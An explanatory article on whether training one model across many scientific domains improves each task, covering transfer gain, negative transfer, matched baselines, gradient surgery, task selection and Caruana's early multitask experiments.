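# Does training one AI model on many scientific domains make it better at each?

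## What is positive transfer, and how can it be measured?

Positive transfer is a machine-learning model's improvement on one task from also training on data from other tasks. Educational psychologists were the first to study transfer, and they studied it in people. *Sharing-to-learn and learning-to-share; Fitting together Meta, Multi-Task, and Transfer Learning* (Upadhyay, Phlypo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who already rides a motorbike and so has less to learn about driving a car. In science, the question is whether one model trained on molecules, DNA, weather and text together predicts each of these better than a model built for that subject alone.

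Suppose a laboratory wants to predict which candidate drugs will injure the liver, but has results for only 475 molecules and cannot afford to test thousands more. It can train a model on those results alone, or add results from other assays (standardised laboratory tests), such as those for skin reactions and carcinogenicity, in the hope that what the model learns about molecules in general carries over. *Fate-tox* (Ha, Bang and Kim, 2025) makes almost exactly this comparison on public data, training one neural network design on each data set separately and then on several at once. On liver injury, the separately trained model scored 90.5 out of 100 and the jointly trained one 91.9.

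That is mildly good news for the laboratory, though how good depends on what else differed between the two models and how the laboratory plans to use the number.

### The vocabulary

A *task* is one prediction or control problem with its own data and its own score, such as predicting liver injury or predicting skin reactions. A *domain* is a family of tasks that share a subject and a kind of data, such as gene regulation or fluid flow. Upadhyay and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a space of inputs plus the probability distribution the examples come from, so two liver data sets from different chemical libraries could count as two domains. A *modality* is a form of data, such as text, images, DNA sequence or molecular structure.

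A *specialist* is a model trained for one task or domain. A *generalist* is a single model trained on many tasks, domains or modalities, with one set of weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training changes). These labels depend on the comparison. A model that covers 244 proteins is a generalist compared with 244 single-protein models, but a specialist compared with a model that also handles medical text.

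*Joint training* means training one model on several tasks at the same time. The model usually has a *shared trunk*, the layers that every task uses, and *heads*, small final layers that each belong to one task. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal, 2025) uses a simple version of this design. Its network passes a description of a compound's structure through one shared layer of 500 units to 244 outputs, each predicting whether the compound acts on a particular protein. Results for any protein adjust the trunk, but only a protein's own results adjust its head. Most of the table of 50,522 compounds by 244 proteins is empty because not every compound has been tested on every protein, and training skips the gaps.

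The other common route is *pretraining and fine-tuning*, in which a model trains first on broad data and then on data for the target task. A materials group might pretrain on the energy it takes to form a crystal, for which large databases exist, and fine-tune on a property that few laboratories have measured. Predicting that property is a *data-poor task*, one with too few labelled examples for a specialist to learn it well.

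### The transfer gain

A convenient measure is the *transfer gain*, the fall in a task's error due to the other data, as a share of the specialist's error:

transfer gain = (specialist error − joint error) / specialist error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained only on liver data gets 20% of molecules wrong and a jointly trained model gets 15% wrong. The gain is (20 − 15) / 20, or +25%, because the joint model makes a quarter fewer mistakes. If a model trained only on skin reactions also gets 20% wrong but the joint model gets 23% wrong, the gain is (20 − 23) / 20, or −15%. A positive gain is called positive transfer, and a negative gain, where training on other data made the model worse at the task, is called *negative transfer*.

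The formula needs an error measure that is zero for a perfect model. Ha and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive molecule above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 50%. We can therefore use 100 minus AUROC as the error, which is the percentage of such pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Their results, converted to this error, are as follows.

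| Task | Molecules (test set) | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into the brain | 2,039 (204) | 70.15 | 71.16 | 3.4% |
| Liver injury | 475 (96) | 90.53 | 91.86 | 14.0% |
| Skin reaction | 403 (82) | 73.33 | 74.10 | 2.9% |
| Carcinogenicity | 276 (55) | 84.16 | 84.78 | 3.9% |

The liver result is a gain of 1.5% relative to the score, or 14% relative to the error. Both figures are correct, but either one alone gives a rather different impression from the other. Dividing by the error makes sense near the top of the scale, where few mistakes remain, but it turns tiny absolute differences into large percentages when the specialist is nearly perfect.

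Random variation between training runs can also produce an apparent gain. Ha and colleagues repeated each training run three times. The carcinogenicity gain was 0.6 points, but the specialist's score had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across runs, so the gain could easily be luck. The liver gain is more convincing, at 1.3 points with a spread of about half a point, though 96 test molecules is still not many.

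Researchers who work with many tasks usually average the changes in performance across them. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (Vandenhende, Georgoulis and colleagues, 2020), a survey of image-analysis models, calculates each task's change relative to the specialist model's score, flips the sign where a lower score is better, and reports the mean. *Single-Input Multi-Output Model Merging* (2025) still uses that measure.

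### The definition of negative transfer

"Worse" has to mean worse than something, and Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, pinned down what. Call the data from other tasks the source data, S, and the data of the task of interest the target data, T. Let A be a training algorithm, and R the expected error, on the target task, of the model that A produces. Negative transfer occurs when

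R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. The left side minus the right side is the *negative transfer gap*. Reverse its sign, divide by the specialist's error, and the result is the transfer gain, provided that the specialist came from the same algorithm.

Wang and colleagues use the same algorithm A on both sides because the alternatives don't work. If they compared the best possible algorithm that has the source data with the best possible algorithm that lacks it, negative transfer could never happen, since the first could always ignore the source data and match the second. If they compared a particular algorithm with the best possible specialist, a mediocre algorithm that never uses the source data would wrongly count as a case of negative transfer.

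For someone choosing a tool, though, the comparison with the best specialist is still more useful, because Wang's definition only tests whether the extra data helped a model, not whether that model is the best choice. In the skin-reaction task, Ha and colleagues also tried a support vector machine, a much older and simpler method, on a plain list of each molecule's substructures. It scored 73.1, within a point of the joint model. Reports of transfer often don't distinguish between the two comparisons, even though a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

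The definition also ties every result to an algorithm and an amount of target data, so a claim that source data "transfers" to a task is incomplete without both. In one image experiment, Wang and colleagues used product photographs from Amazon to help a model classify photographs from an ordinary camera. With no labelled camera photographs, the Amazon pictures added 73.7 points of accuracy. With half of the camera training photographs labelled, they reduced accuracy by 4.6 points. With the same half labelled, a modified algorithm that learned to give less weight to unhelpful source examples still gained 4.1 points.

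### The matched comparison

A *matched comparison* gives the generalist and the specialist the same target data, model size, compute and tuning effort. Without these controls, a reported gain can come from something other than training on many domains.

A large generalist may beat a small specialist partly because of its size. Larger networks have more *capacity*, meaning that they can store and represent more, and generalists tend to be large. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) made translation models up to four times as deep and found that performance improved on both target languages. Making the generalist and specialist the same size is not quite fair either, because a huge network trained on 475 molecules may memorise them. It is more sensible to allow the specialist any size up to the generalist's.

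Models of the same size can use different amounts of compute. Vandenhende and colleagues tested joint models that label the objects in an indoor photograph and estimate their distance. One of these, PAP-Net, beat the specialists by 12.1% on average, but it used 25 times as many operations per image (4,800 billion, against 192 billion for the pair of specialists). The plain design with a shared trunk needed only 133 billion and gained 0.4%. PAP-Net may well exploit the link between objects and distance, but these figures don't show how well the specialists would do with 25 times the computation.

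A generalist may also have seen more target data than the specialist. Suppose the laboratory downloads a generalist pretrained on a public database that includes 3,000 liver results, and this generalist beats a specialist trained on 475. Much of the gain may come from the additional liver data, which the specialist could also have used, rather than from transfer.

Comparing at a single sample size is a weakness in its own right, and Millinghoffer and colleagues avoid it by fitting a learning curve, which describes how a task's score rises with data:

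score = c − exp(b − a·n − a′·n′)

Here n is the number of target measurements, n′ is the number of measurements from all other tasks, b sets where the curve begins, and c is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited data. The ratio a′/a tells us how much a measurement from another task helps compared with a measurement of the target. If it is 0.01, a hundred results on other proteins help as much as one result on this one. Joint training can also raise or lower the ceiling c, which this ratio does not capture.

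Poor tuning of the specialist is probably the most common trap, because it can happen without any intent to mislead. Every network has settings that its builders must choose by trial, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Xin and colleagues simulated the usual shortcut of trying three widely spaced learning rates. The choice of which three to try changed the result six to seven times as much as random variation between identical runs did. They were testing special algorithms for multi-task training, and many of the published gains vanished once they tuned the plain baseline properly, but the same problem applies to comparisons of generalists and specialists. To avoid it, Vandenhende and colleagues ran the same grid of 12 settings for every model.

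Weak baselines are common in neighbouring fields. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method on fluid equations, and judged that 60 used a weak baseline. Toxicity prediction has a similar problem, and *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) lists the comparability of published models among the field's unresolved issues.

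A fifth problem is that training and test data can overlap even when everything else matches. Chemists make molecules in series that vary a common core, so a random split puts close relatives of the test molecules in the training set and inflates the scores. Millinghoffer and colleagues therefore keep all compounds with the same core on the same side of the split. *ToxLens* (2026), a toxicity-prediction framework, removes near-duplicates before splitting.

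Joint training can also leak information about the test set. The same molecule can be in the liver test set and the skin training set. If compounds that harm one organ tend to harm others, the skin result gives the generalist information about the test molecule that the specialist lacks. Ha and colleagues combined existing training sets into one and existing test sets into another, which does not by itself prevent this overlap. Whether the overlap is a problem depends on how the model will be used. A laboratory that will already have skin results for its new molecules can fairly use them, but one that screens molecules nobody has ever tested will see a smaller gain than the paper reported.

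The measured benefit of joint training can shrink when the models being compared are more closely matched. In *Multi-task deep learning models for mechanism-based prediction of developmental and reproductive toxicity*, Ahn, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained the same network design on 23 assays, both as 23 separate models and as one joint model. The average scores were about the same, though a few assays with little data improved slightly with joint training.

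### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Breadth helps" can mean that training on many domains improves performance on average, on every task, or on tasks that were not in the training set. People use these meanings interchangeably, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

An average can rise while individual tasks get worse. In the invented laboratory above, a 25% gain on liver and a 15% loss on skin average to a 5% gain. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* reports a real case from a search for new antibiotics. Joint training raised AUROC (here on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.010, 0.025 and 0.009 for activity against three species of bacteria, but lowered it by 0.011 for cytotoxicity, the tendency to kill cells. The mean rose by about 0.008, but the loss on cytotoxicity matters for a drug meant for patients.

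A single well-run counterexample is enough to disprove the general rule that broader training helps every task, and there are plenty. *Towards overcoming data scarcity in materials science* (2022) found that, for 9 of 19 materials properties, models pretrained on formation energies and then fine-tuned did worse than models trained from scratch. The more modest claim that broader training helps some tasks under some conditions still holds.

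To measure transfer to a new task, researchers need to hold out the whole task, not just some of its molecules, because a joint model that improves on all of its 244 proteins may be no use on a 245th. If the new task has no labelled examples, there is no specialist to train, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* that Wang's gap then can't be computed. Researchers can instead fine-tune the generalist on a small number of results, such as 50, train a specialist from scratch on the same 50, and compare the two.

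Some people propose a *narrow-science policy* of building separate, limited scientific models instead of general ones. How much scientific accuracy this policy would lose depends on how far generalists outperform matched specialists on the tasks scientists care about.

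## Why does learning one task help or hurt another?

Data from a second task averages out some of the noise in the first task's measurements, but it also pulls the model towards the second task's answer. Transfer is positive when the benefit of less noise outweighs the harm from this pull, and in the simplest case we can work out exactly when that happens.

### Pooling two averages

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how strongly a family of molecules binds to protein 1, on average. It has n₁ measurements for protein 1 and n₂ for a related protein 2. Each measurement has random noise with variance s², and the true averages for the two proteins differ by d. If the laboratory uses only the protein 1 data, the expected squared error of its estimate is

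s²/n₁

If it pools all the data and takes a single average, the noise falls to s²/(n₁ + n₂). But a fraction n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of the data now centres on the wrong value, so the estimate is off by that fraction of d. The expected squared error is the square of this bias plus the remaining noise:

d²·n₂²/(n₁ + n₂)² + s²/(n₁ + n₂)

Pooling helps if this is smaller than s²/n₁. Subtracting s²/(n₁ + n₂) from both sides leaves s²·n₂/(n₁(n₁ + n₂)) on the right, and dividing by n₂²/(n₁ + n₂)² gives

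d² < s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The right side is the variance of the difference between the two measured averages. So pooling helps when the proteins differ by less than the typical error in measuring their difference. Near that threshold, the laboratory can't reliably tell from its own data whether pooling would help.

The table uses s = 1, d = 0.1 and n₂ = 2,000. Its last column shows the lowest error from any weighted average of the two proteins' results.

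| Protein 1 measurements | Protein 1 data alone | Simple pooling | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0500 | 0.0103 | 0.0087 |
| 105 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.0050 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0028 | 0.0005 |

Pooling has a transfer gain of +79% with 20 measurements and −450% with 2,000, even though the proteins are equally similar in both cases. The break-even point is about 105 measurements.

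Swapping n₁ and n₂ doesn't change the condition, so it is the same for both proteins, but the one with less data benefits much more. When protein 1 has 20 measurements and protein 2 has 2,000, protein 1 gains 79% and protein 2 gains 0.8%.

The last column shows that the best weighted average is never worse than using protein 1 alone, so the harm comes from pooling the data crudely. The best average puts 83% of the weight on protein 2 when protein 1 has 20 measurements and 5% when protein 1 has 2,000. But the best weight depends on d, which the laboratory doesn't know. A neural network with a shared trunk and separate heads also pools partially, and it has to learn from the data how much to share.

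For more complicated models, Zhang and colleagues use a bound by Ben-David and colleagues to list the causes of negative transfer. A model's error on the target task is at most the sum of its error on the source task, half of a measure of how much the two tasks' inputs differ, and a constant that depends on the problem. Noisy source data increases the first term, and dissimilar inputs increase the second. However, two assays on the same molecules have identical inputs and can still give opposite results, and only the constant can account for that disagreement. Zhang and colleagues warn that maximum mean discrepancy, a popular similarity measure, can fail for a similar reason, because it compares inputs and ignores how they relate to the answers.

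### Sharing features instead of answers

Two proteins can have very different average binding strengths and still respond to the same properties of a molecule, such as its size and charge. A model can then share the calculation of those properties and learn separately how each protein responds to them. Baxter proved how much data this sharing can save in *Learning Internal Representations* (1995) and worked out the result in detail for neural networks in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000).

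Suppose a trunk with W adjustable weights turns each input into k features, and each of n tasks has a head that combines those features in its own way. Baxter showed that the number of examples each task needs, for performance on the training data to be a reliable guide to performance on new data, grows at most in proportion to

k + W/n

for a fixed level of accuracy. Every task needs enough data to fit its own head, but the tasks split the cost of fitting the trunk. Ignoring constant factors, a trunk with 100,000 weights and 50 features would need about 100,050 examples for a single task, 1,050 per task for 100 tasks, and 150 per task for 1,000 tasks. The total over all tasks rises only from about 100,000 to 150,000.

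In this formula, an extra task never increases the number of examples needed per task. Negative transfer is still possible, because the formula covers only the gap between training error and error on new data. The training error itself is low only if a single set of k features works for all the tasks. If the tasks need different features, the joint model can perform equally badly on old and new data. In the protein example, Baxter's formula describes the reduction in noise but not the bias, which depends on whether the tasks share features.

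The result also concerns only the average error over the n tasks. It gives an upper limit on the data needed, and Baxter proved a matching lower limit only for networks whose units give yes-or-no outputs.

In Baxter's analysis, a new task also needs only about k examples to fit its head if the trunk has already trained on enough tasks. The number of training tasks required is proportional to W, so it would be roughly 100,000 in the example above. Real networks seem to need far fewer. Baxter describes an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked for about 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand weights. But the guarantee only applies to new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, and characters from one writing system have much more in common than liver toxicity and rainfall do.

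### How tasks interfere during training

Even if good shared features exist, training may not find them. At each training step, the computer calculates a *gradient* for each task, which lists how quickly the task's error on the training data, or *loss*, rises as each of the network's weights increases. It then adds the gradients together and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

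Consider a network with only two shared weights, and suppose the gradients are (6, 2) for task 1 and (−1, 1) for task 2. Their sum is (5, 3). For a small step, each task's loss falls by the step size times the dot product of its own gradient with the sum. (To get a dot product, multiply the matching entries and add the results.) With a step size of 0.01:

- Task 1's loss falls by 0.01 × (6×5 + 2×3) = 0.36.
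- Task 2's loss changes by −0.01 × (−1×5 + 1×3) = +0.02, so it gets worse.

Decreasing the second weight would help both tasks, but they need opposite changes to the first. The combined update changes the first weight in the direction that helps task 1, because task 1's gradient is larger. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients *conflicting* if their dot product is negative, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. In this example, the dot product is −4.

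Conflict isn't necessarily a problem. The total loss in the example still fell by 0.34, and for a small step no other direction would have reduced it faster. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high, meaning that the slope changes quickly as the weights move. Each update is based on the slope at the current weights, so on a sharply curved surface it can help the dominant task less, and harm the other more, than that slope predicts. In their two-dimensional illustration, training stalls in a steep valley before it reaches a point that is good for both tasks.

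Limited capacity can also make tasks compete. If a trunk can pass on only one number about each molecule, and one task needs the molecule's size while the other needs its charge, training cannot make the trunk work well for both tasks. A larger trunk can pass on both numbers. This fits what Xin and colleagues found, that deeper translation models improved on both languages, although larger models often do better on single tasks too.

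A task with a lot of data can also crowd out one with little. Xin and colleagues had 40.9 million training examples for English-to-French translation and 0.6 million for English-to-Romanian. If they had drawn examples in proportion to the data, a batch of 1,024 would have contained about 15 Romanian ones. A task can also dominate because of the units of its loss. On a set of street photographs, the loss for labelling objects was about ten times as large as the loss for estimating distance, and most of the best trade-offs between the two tasks gave labelling less than a fifth of the weight.

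### Gradient surgery

Yu and colleagues proposed a method called PCGrad, which removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another task's before adding the gradients up.

1. Calculate the dot product g₁·g₂. If it is zero or positive, leave both gradients alone.
2. If it is negative, replace g₁ with g₁ − (g₁·g₂/|g₂|²)g₂, where |g₂|² is the dot product of g₂ with itself. In the example, this gives (6, 2) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (4, 4), which is at right angles to g₂.
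3. Do the same to g₂, using the original g₁. This gives (−1, 1) + 0.1 × (6, 2) = (−0.4, 1.2).
4. Add the results to get (3.6, 5.2), and take the step.

Task 1's loss now falls by 0.32 instead of 0.36, and task 2's falls by 0.016 instead of rising by 0.02. The total falls by 0.336 instead of 0.34, so with a step this small, surgery improves the balance between the tasks but not the total. Surgery can reduce the total more than the original update only when the step is large enough for curvature to matter, as the theory of Yu and colleagues also requires.

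With more than two tasks, the method repeats the comparison with every other task in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this random order matters a lot in practice, and suggests that removing the "conflicting" part may therefore not always be right. Surgery can also stop training too early. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, it reduces both to zero, even if one is much larger and the total loss could still fall. Yu and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since each step uses a random batch of data.

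They reported that a joint network with surgery reached 71% accuracy on an image benchmark split into 20 tasks, compared with 67.7% for separately trained networks. On simulated robot-arm tasks, a joint network with surgery learned all 10 tasks in one set and about 70% of the 50 in another, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in each. Separately trained networks eventually did as well, but they needed about 2 million more samples of experience on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

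### Does surgery beat a weighted sum?

A much simpler way to help a neglected task is to multiply its loss by a larger fixed number before adding the losses together. Gradient surgery does something very similar. In the example, the final gradient, (3.6, 5.2), is exactly 1.1 times task 1's original gradient plus 3 times task 2's. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proved that, in general, gradient surgery changes the weights of the tasks at each step, with some randomness if there are more than two tasks.

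Reweighting tasks at every step did no better than choosing good weights once when Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese. They compared gradient surgery and several other reweighting methods with 54 ordinary models, trained using nine fixed mixtures of the two languages and six learning rates. From the ordinary models they drew the curve of best compromises, where one language can improve only at the other's expense. Every reweighting method landed on that curve. The researchers had used a small network so that the tasks would compete, which should have favoured the reweighting methods. With French and Romanian, one fixed mixture of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages, while the reweighting methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse on new text.

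Gradient surgery also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate gradient for every task. In the translation experiments, it cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. An ordinary network four times as deep ran at about the same speed, so extra capacity was the better use of the compute.

Kurin and colleagues found that even the plain sum, with every weight equal to one, did as well as the special methods once they added standard protections against overfitting (memorising the training examples). On a face-recognition data set with 40 tasks, surgery took about 35 times as long per pass through the data and had no clear advantage. When they repeated Yu and colleagues' robot-arm tests, surgery's average on the 50 tasks was slightly higher, but not significantly, and a run took over a week instead of about 15 hours. They suspect the plain sum did badly in the original tests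 because the rewards for different tasks were on different scales.

Their results also cast doubt on the explanation for why surgery helps. If conflicting gradients stopped a network from learning, its loss would stay high on the training data. On the face data, training on the plain sum of the task losses quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, and the remaining problem was overfitting. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods help mainly by adding noise or by stopping short of a perfect fit, both of which reduce overfitting. I find this convincing for networks that can easily fit their data, but less so for networks that are too small, since the translation models showed a trade-off even on the training data.

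The two studies disagree about how much the weights matter. On the street photographs, Xin and colleagues found balance crucial, whereas Kurin and colleagues did fine with equal weights. This may be because Kurin and colleagues picked the best moment in training separately for each score, which could hide some of the effect of an imbalance. Published baselines are also unreliable. The published error rates that Xin and colleagues collected for the plain sum on the face data range from 8.71% to 9.99%. That spread is about five times the improvement that Yu and colleagues reported on the same data over an earlier special method, from 8.95% to 8.69%.

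Neither study used scientific data. Searching for good weights also gets harder as tasks are added. Nine mixtures cover two tasks reasonably well, but the equivalent grid for 25 tasks would be too large to run. An automatic method that gets close to the best fixed weights in one run could therefore still be useful.

### A learned version for molecules

Minot and Schneider (2025) developed such a method, *AIM*, for predicting molecular properties. Surgery treats any angle above 90 degrees as a conflict, while AIM learns a separate threshold for each pair of tasks, which determines how much of the conflicting part it removes. It sets these thresholds using 10% of the training data, held back for this purpose.

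They tested it on 25 drug-related properties, such as how the body absorbs and breaks down a compound. The figures below are the average amounts by which each joint model's error exceeded the specialists'.

| Method | 10,000 training molecules | 250,000 training molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 117.5% | 19.4% |
| Gradient surgery | 310.7% | 29.2% |
| AIM, one threshold per pair | 88.6% | 16.4% |

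AIM has a clear advantage with little data, but with 250,000 molecules its lead over the plain sum is well within the variation between runs. Gradient surgery did worse than the plain sum here, though it did better on a second benchmark of quantum-chemical properties. Minot and Schneider report only one plain-sum result for each amount of data, so trying a range of weights, as Xin did, might have closed some of the gap.

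The specialists trained on the full data set of about 274,000 molecules, so the 10,000-molecule column is weak evidence about transfer. The 250,000-molecule column is closer to a matched comparison, and there the joint models were still 16% to 29% worse. However, each specialist used a whole network for a single task, so the joint models' limited capacity may explain part of the gap.

The learned thresholds also give some information about which tasks are compatible. In the quantum-chemistry benchmark, AIM left the gradients of four closely related energy properties almost unchanged, but increasingly separated those of heat capacity and one electronic property.

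### Choosing which tasks to train together

Another option is to leave out the tasks that do harm. Twenty possible helper tasks give over a million combinations, so trying them all is rarely possible. A common shortcut is to train the target task with one helper at a time and keep the helpers that improve it. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (Li, Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) did this for a set of 51 classification tasks, and each of the four target tasks it shows had both helpful and harmful partners.

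Testing tasks in pairs can be misleading, though. In the protein example, suppose protein 1 and two other proteins have 2,000 measurements each, and the other two have true averages 0.1 above and 0.1 below protein 1's. Pooling protein 1's data with either one raises the squared error from 0.0005 to about 0.0028, so a pairwise test would reject both. Pooling all three cancels the bias and cuts the error to about 0.00017, which is 67% lower than with protein 1's data alone.

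Li and colleagues therefore measure helpers in groups. They train models on the target together with random sets of helpers, and record the target's loss each time. They then fit a linear regression that gives each helper a score, so that the scores in a set add up to a prediction of the loss, and keep the helpers whose scores fall below a cutoff. The number of training runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of helpers, instead of doubling with each new one. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.8 on sets not used to fit the regression. The method scored about four times as high as earlier approximations at telling helpful sets from harmful ones. Because it adds up individual scores, it can't fully represent cases like the two proteins above, where the value of one helper depends on the presence of another. Li and colleagues note that adding terms for pairs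 would address this, but the number of training runs would then grow with the square of the number of helpers.

In *BandiK*, Millinghoffer, Formanek and colleagues (2025) apply task selection to drug discovery, with 22 protein targets and 31,006 compounds. Each target has about 2.1 million possible sets of helper targets. They first train networks on each target alone, on every pair, on every set of 21, and on all 22 together. This makes 276 combinations, each repeated on 500 random splits of the data. They use the results to map which targets help or harm which others, and then to propose 398 promising sets. A *multi-armed bandit*, a procedure for dividing a limited number of trials among competing options, then allocates 150,000 more training runs to find the best set for each target. Each run produces a score for every target in the set, so these runs yielded nearly 1.4 million scores.

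Anyone who picks the best of hundreds of sets of tasks also needs to check the winner on fresh data, because part of its lead will be luck. The larger obstacle is the computation needed to train a model on each set. Millinghoffer and colleagues could do so many runs because their networks had only two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. A large generalist model may take weeks to train once, so its developer has to choose training domains with far less evidence.

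## What did multitask research find before scientific foundation models?

Researchers have compared joint and separate training since the 1990s, when networks were small enough to train dozens of times. They later repeated the comparison on language, images, speech and translation. Joint training helped some tasks a lot and hurt others, and which tasks gained often depended on the size of the model.

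### Caruana's experiments

Rich Caruana, then at Carnegie Mellon University, did much of the early work. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) trained small networks to steer a simulated car from a strip of road image 32 pixels wide. One network learned only to steer, while another also learned eight other tasks, such as finding the edges of the road and judging how bright its surface was. Both trained on the same images, so the extra tasks added labels but no examples.

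He applied the same approach to photographs of hallway doors taken by a robot's camera, and to predicting what a robot's sensors would register further along its path. The table shows some of the results, with transfer gain calculated as in the first section.

| Task | Error, trained alone | Error, trained jointly | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.069 | 0.058 | 15.9% |
| Finding the doorknob | 0.081 | 0.062 | 23.5% |
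| Single or double door | 0.086 | 0.059 | 31.4% |
| Robot's sensors, 1 metre ahead | 0.074 | 0.076 | −2.7% |
| Robot's sensors, 8 metres ahead | 0.183 | 0.165 | 9.8% |

These comparisons were fairly careful for their time. For steering, Caruana tried four sizes of single-task network and compared the joint network with the best of them, but he didn't tune the joint network's size. The small loss at 1 metre was not statistically significant, but he suspected it was part of a pattern in which joint training helps hard tasks most because they have more room to improve, possibly at the expense of easy ones.

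*Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, an earlier paper by Caruana, reports the same steering errors but gives the improvement as 19%, because it divides by the joint network's error instead of the single-task network's. Measured against the average single-task network instead of the best one, the improvement is 28% when divided by the single-task error and 38% when divided by the joint network's error.

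The pneumonia study is closer to a real scientific use. It used data from 78 hospitals on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and aimed to identify low-risk patients who could stay at home. Hospitals had 30 measurements, such as age and pulse, before admitting a patient, and 35 laboratory results that usually came only afterwards. Doctors wouldn't have the laboratory results when deciding whether to admit someone, so the network couldn't use them as inputs. Caruana instead trained the network to predict them as extra outputs, then ignored those predictions when using it.

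The 30% of patients that the single-task network judged safest had a death rate of 2.10%, compared with 1.97% for the 30% that the joint network judged safest. That is about 63 deaths versus 59 among 3,000 selected patients. The gains ranged from about 6% to 12% depending on how many patients the network had to select, and the two largest were not statistically significant. Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell report a gain of 10–50% on the same problem, but that figure combines joint training with a new method of learning to rank patients by risk. The ranking method alone cut errors by 10–40%, so it probably accounts for most of the total.

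An extra output can also help one part of a task and harm another. Caruana gave the pneumonia network a second output that predicted survival in the ordinary way instead of by ranking. With it, errors fell by 10.8% for the safest tenth of patients but rose by 1.9% for the safest half.

### How an extra output helps

Extra outputs might improve a network for reasons unrelated to the content of the extra tasks, for example by adding noise that discourages memorisation. To check this, Caruana randomly shuffled the extra labels among the training examples, which removed only their connection to the inputs and the main task. The benefit disappeared, and the joint networks did about as well as the single-task ones. He also found that joint networks larger than all the single-task networks combined still outperformed them, so the gain didn't come from limiting the network's capacity.

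His explanation starts with the noise-averaging that the previous section worked through, and adds several other mechanisms. One of them works even when the labels contain no noise. Suppose two tasks both depend on a feature F that is hard to calculate and a feature A that is easy:

- Task 1 is true if A or F is true.
- Task 2 is true if F is true or A is false.

When A is true, task 1 is true regardless of F, so its answer gives no information about F. Task 2's answer, however, equals F. When A is false, the roles are reversed. Learning both tasks therefore gives a network information about F from every example, instead of only some.

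A second mechanism, which Caruana calls eavesdropping, applies when a feature is easy to learn from one task but hard to learn from another. The network can learn the feature from the first task and use it for the other. Noisy or scarce data can also make it hard to tell which inputs matter, and training on another task that uses the same inputs makes the relevant ones easier to identify.

The last mechanism affects which of several solutions the network finds. Caruana built a pair of tasks where the first had two good solutions, A and B, and the second had A and C. When neither task favoured one of its solutions over the other, networks trained on both usually settled on A, the shared solution. When he changed the first task to strongly favour B, the second usually ended up at C, even though it still favoured neither A nor C. Joint training can therefore move a task away from a solution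 as well as towards one. This effect persists with unlimited data, whereas the other mechanisms matter only while a task has too few examples for the network to learn the features from that task alone.

Unrelated tasks can use different parts of a shared layer. Caruana trained one network on 120 artificial functions, some of which used the same variables, and measured how much each pair relied on the same hidden units. Related functions shared more units, and functions with no variables in common tended to use different ones, even though the network wasn't told which functions were related.

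Tasks reach their best performance at different points in training, so Caruana advised saving a copy of the network when each task peaked. He also advised using a single-task network wherever it did better, while still including that task in the joint network to help the others. This produces several sets of weights rather than one generalist model in the sense used here. Much of the early evidence for multitask learning therefore shows that training on other tasks helps, which is a weaker claim than that one model can do every task best.

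### Language, vision and speech

Researchers took longer to study the harm from joint training. Zhang and colleagues credit the first study of negative transfer to Rosenstein and colleagues, who concluded in 2005 that transfer can hurt performance when tasks are too dissimilar.

In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) trained a network on several language tasks together. The hardest was semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom in a sentence. The others included labelled tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and names, and a language model that learned from unlabelled Wikipedia text. Adding the language model helped most, cutting the share of words labelled wrongly in semantic role labelling from roughly 17% to just over 14%. The labelled tasks generally helped much less. In hindsight, this was an early sign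 that a huge amount of general text could help more than a few carefully chosen tasks.

In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained a network called MultiModel on eight tasks at once: image recognition, image captioning, speech recognition, sentence parsing and four translation directions. Compared with training the same network on each task alone, joint training raised accuracy from 23% to 41% on speech and from 97% to 98% on parsing, but lowered it from 67% to 66% on images. The speech gain was large, but the starting point was very weak. MultiModel passed Wang's test for positive transfer on some tasks, but it was well behind the best specialist models of the day. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 86% of images, compared with about 95% for the leading image models.

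In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2020), Standley, Zamir and colleagues trained networks on different combinations of five vision tasks, including labelling objects, estimating depth and detecting edges. A single network trained on all five often did worse than separate networks for each task. Splitting the tasks into a few well-chosen groups, with one network per group, could beat both approaches while using the same amount of computation when the networks were run.

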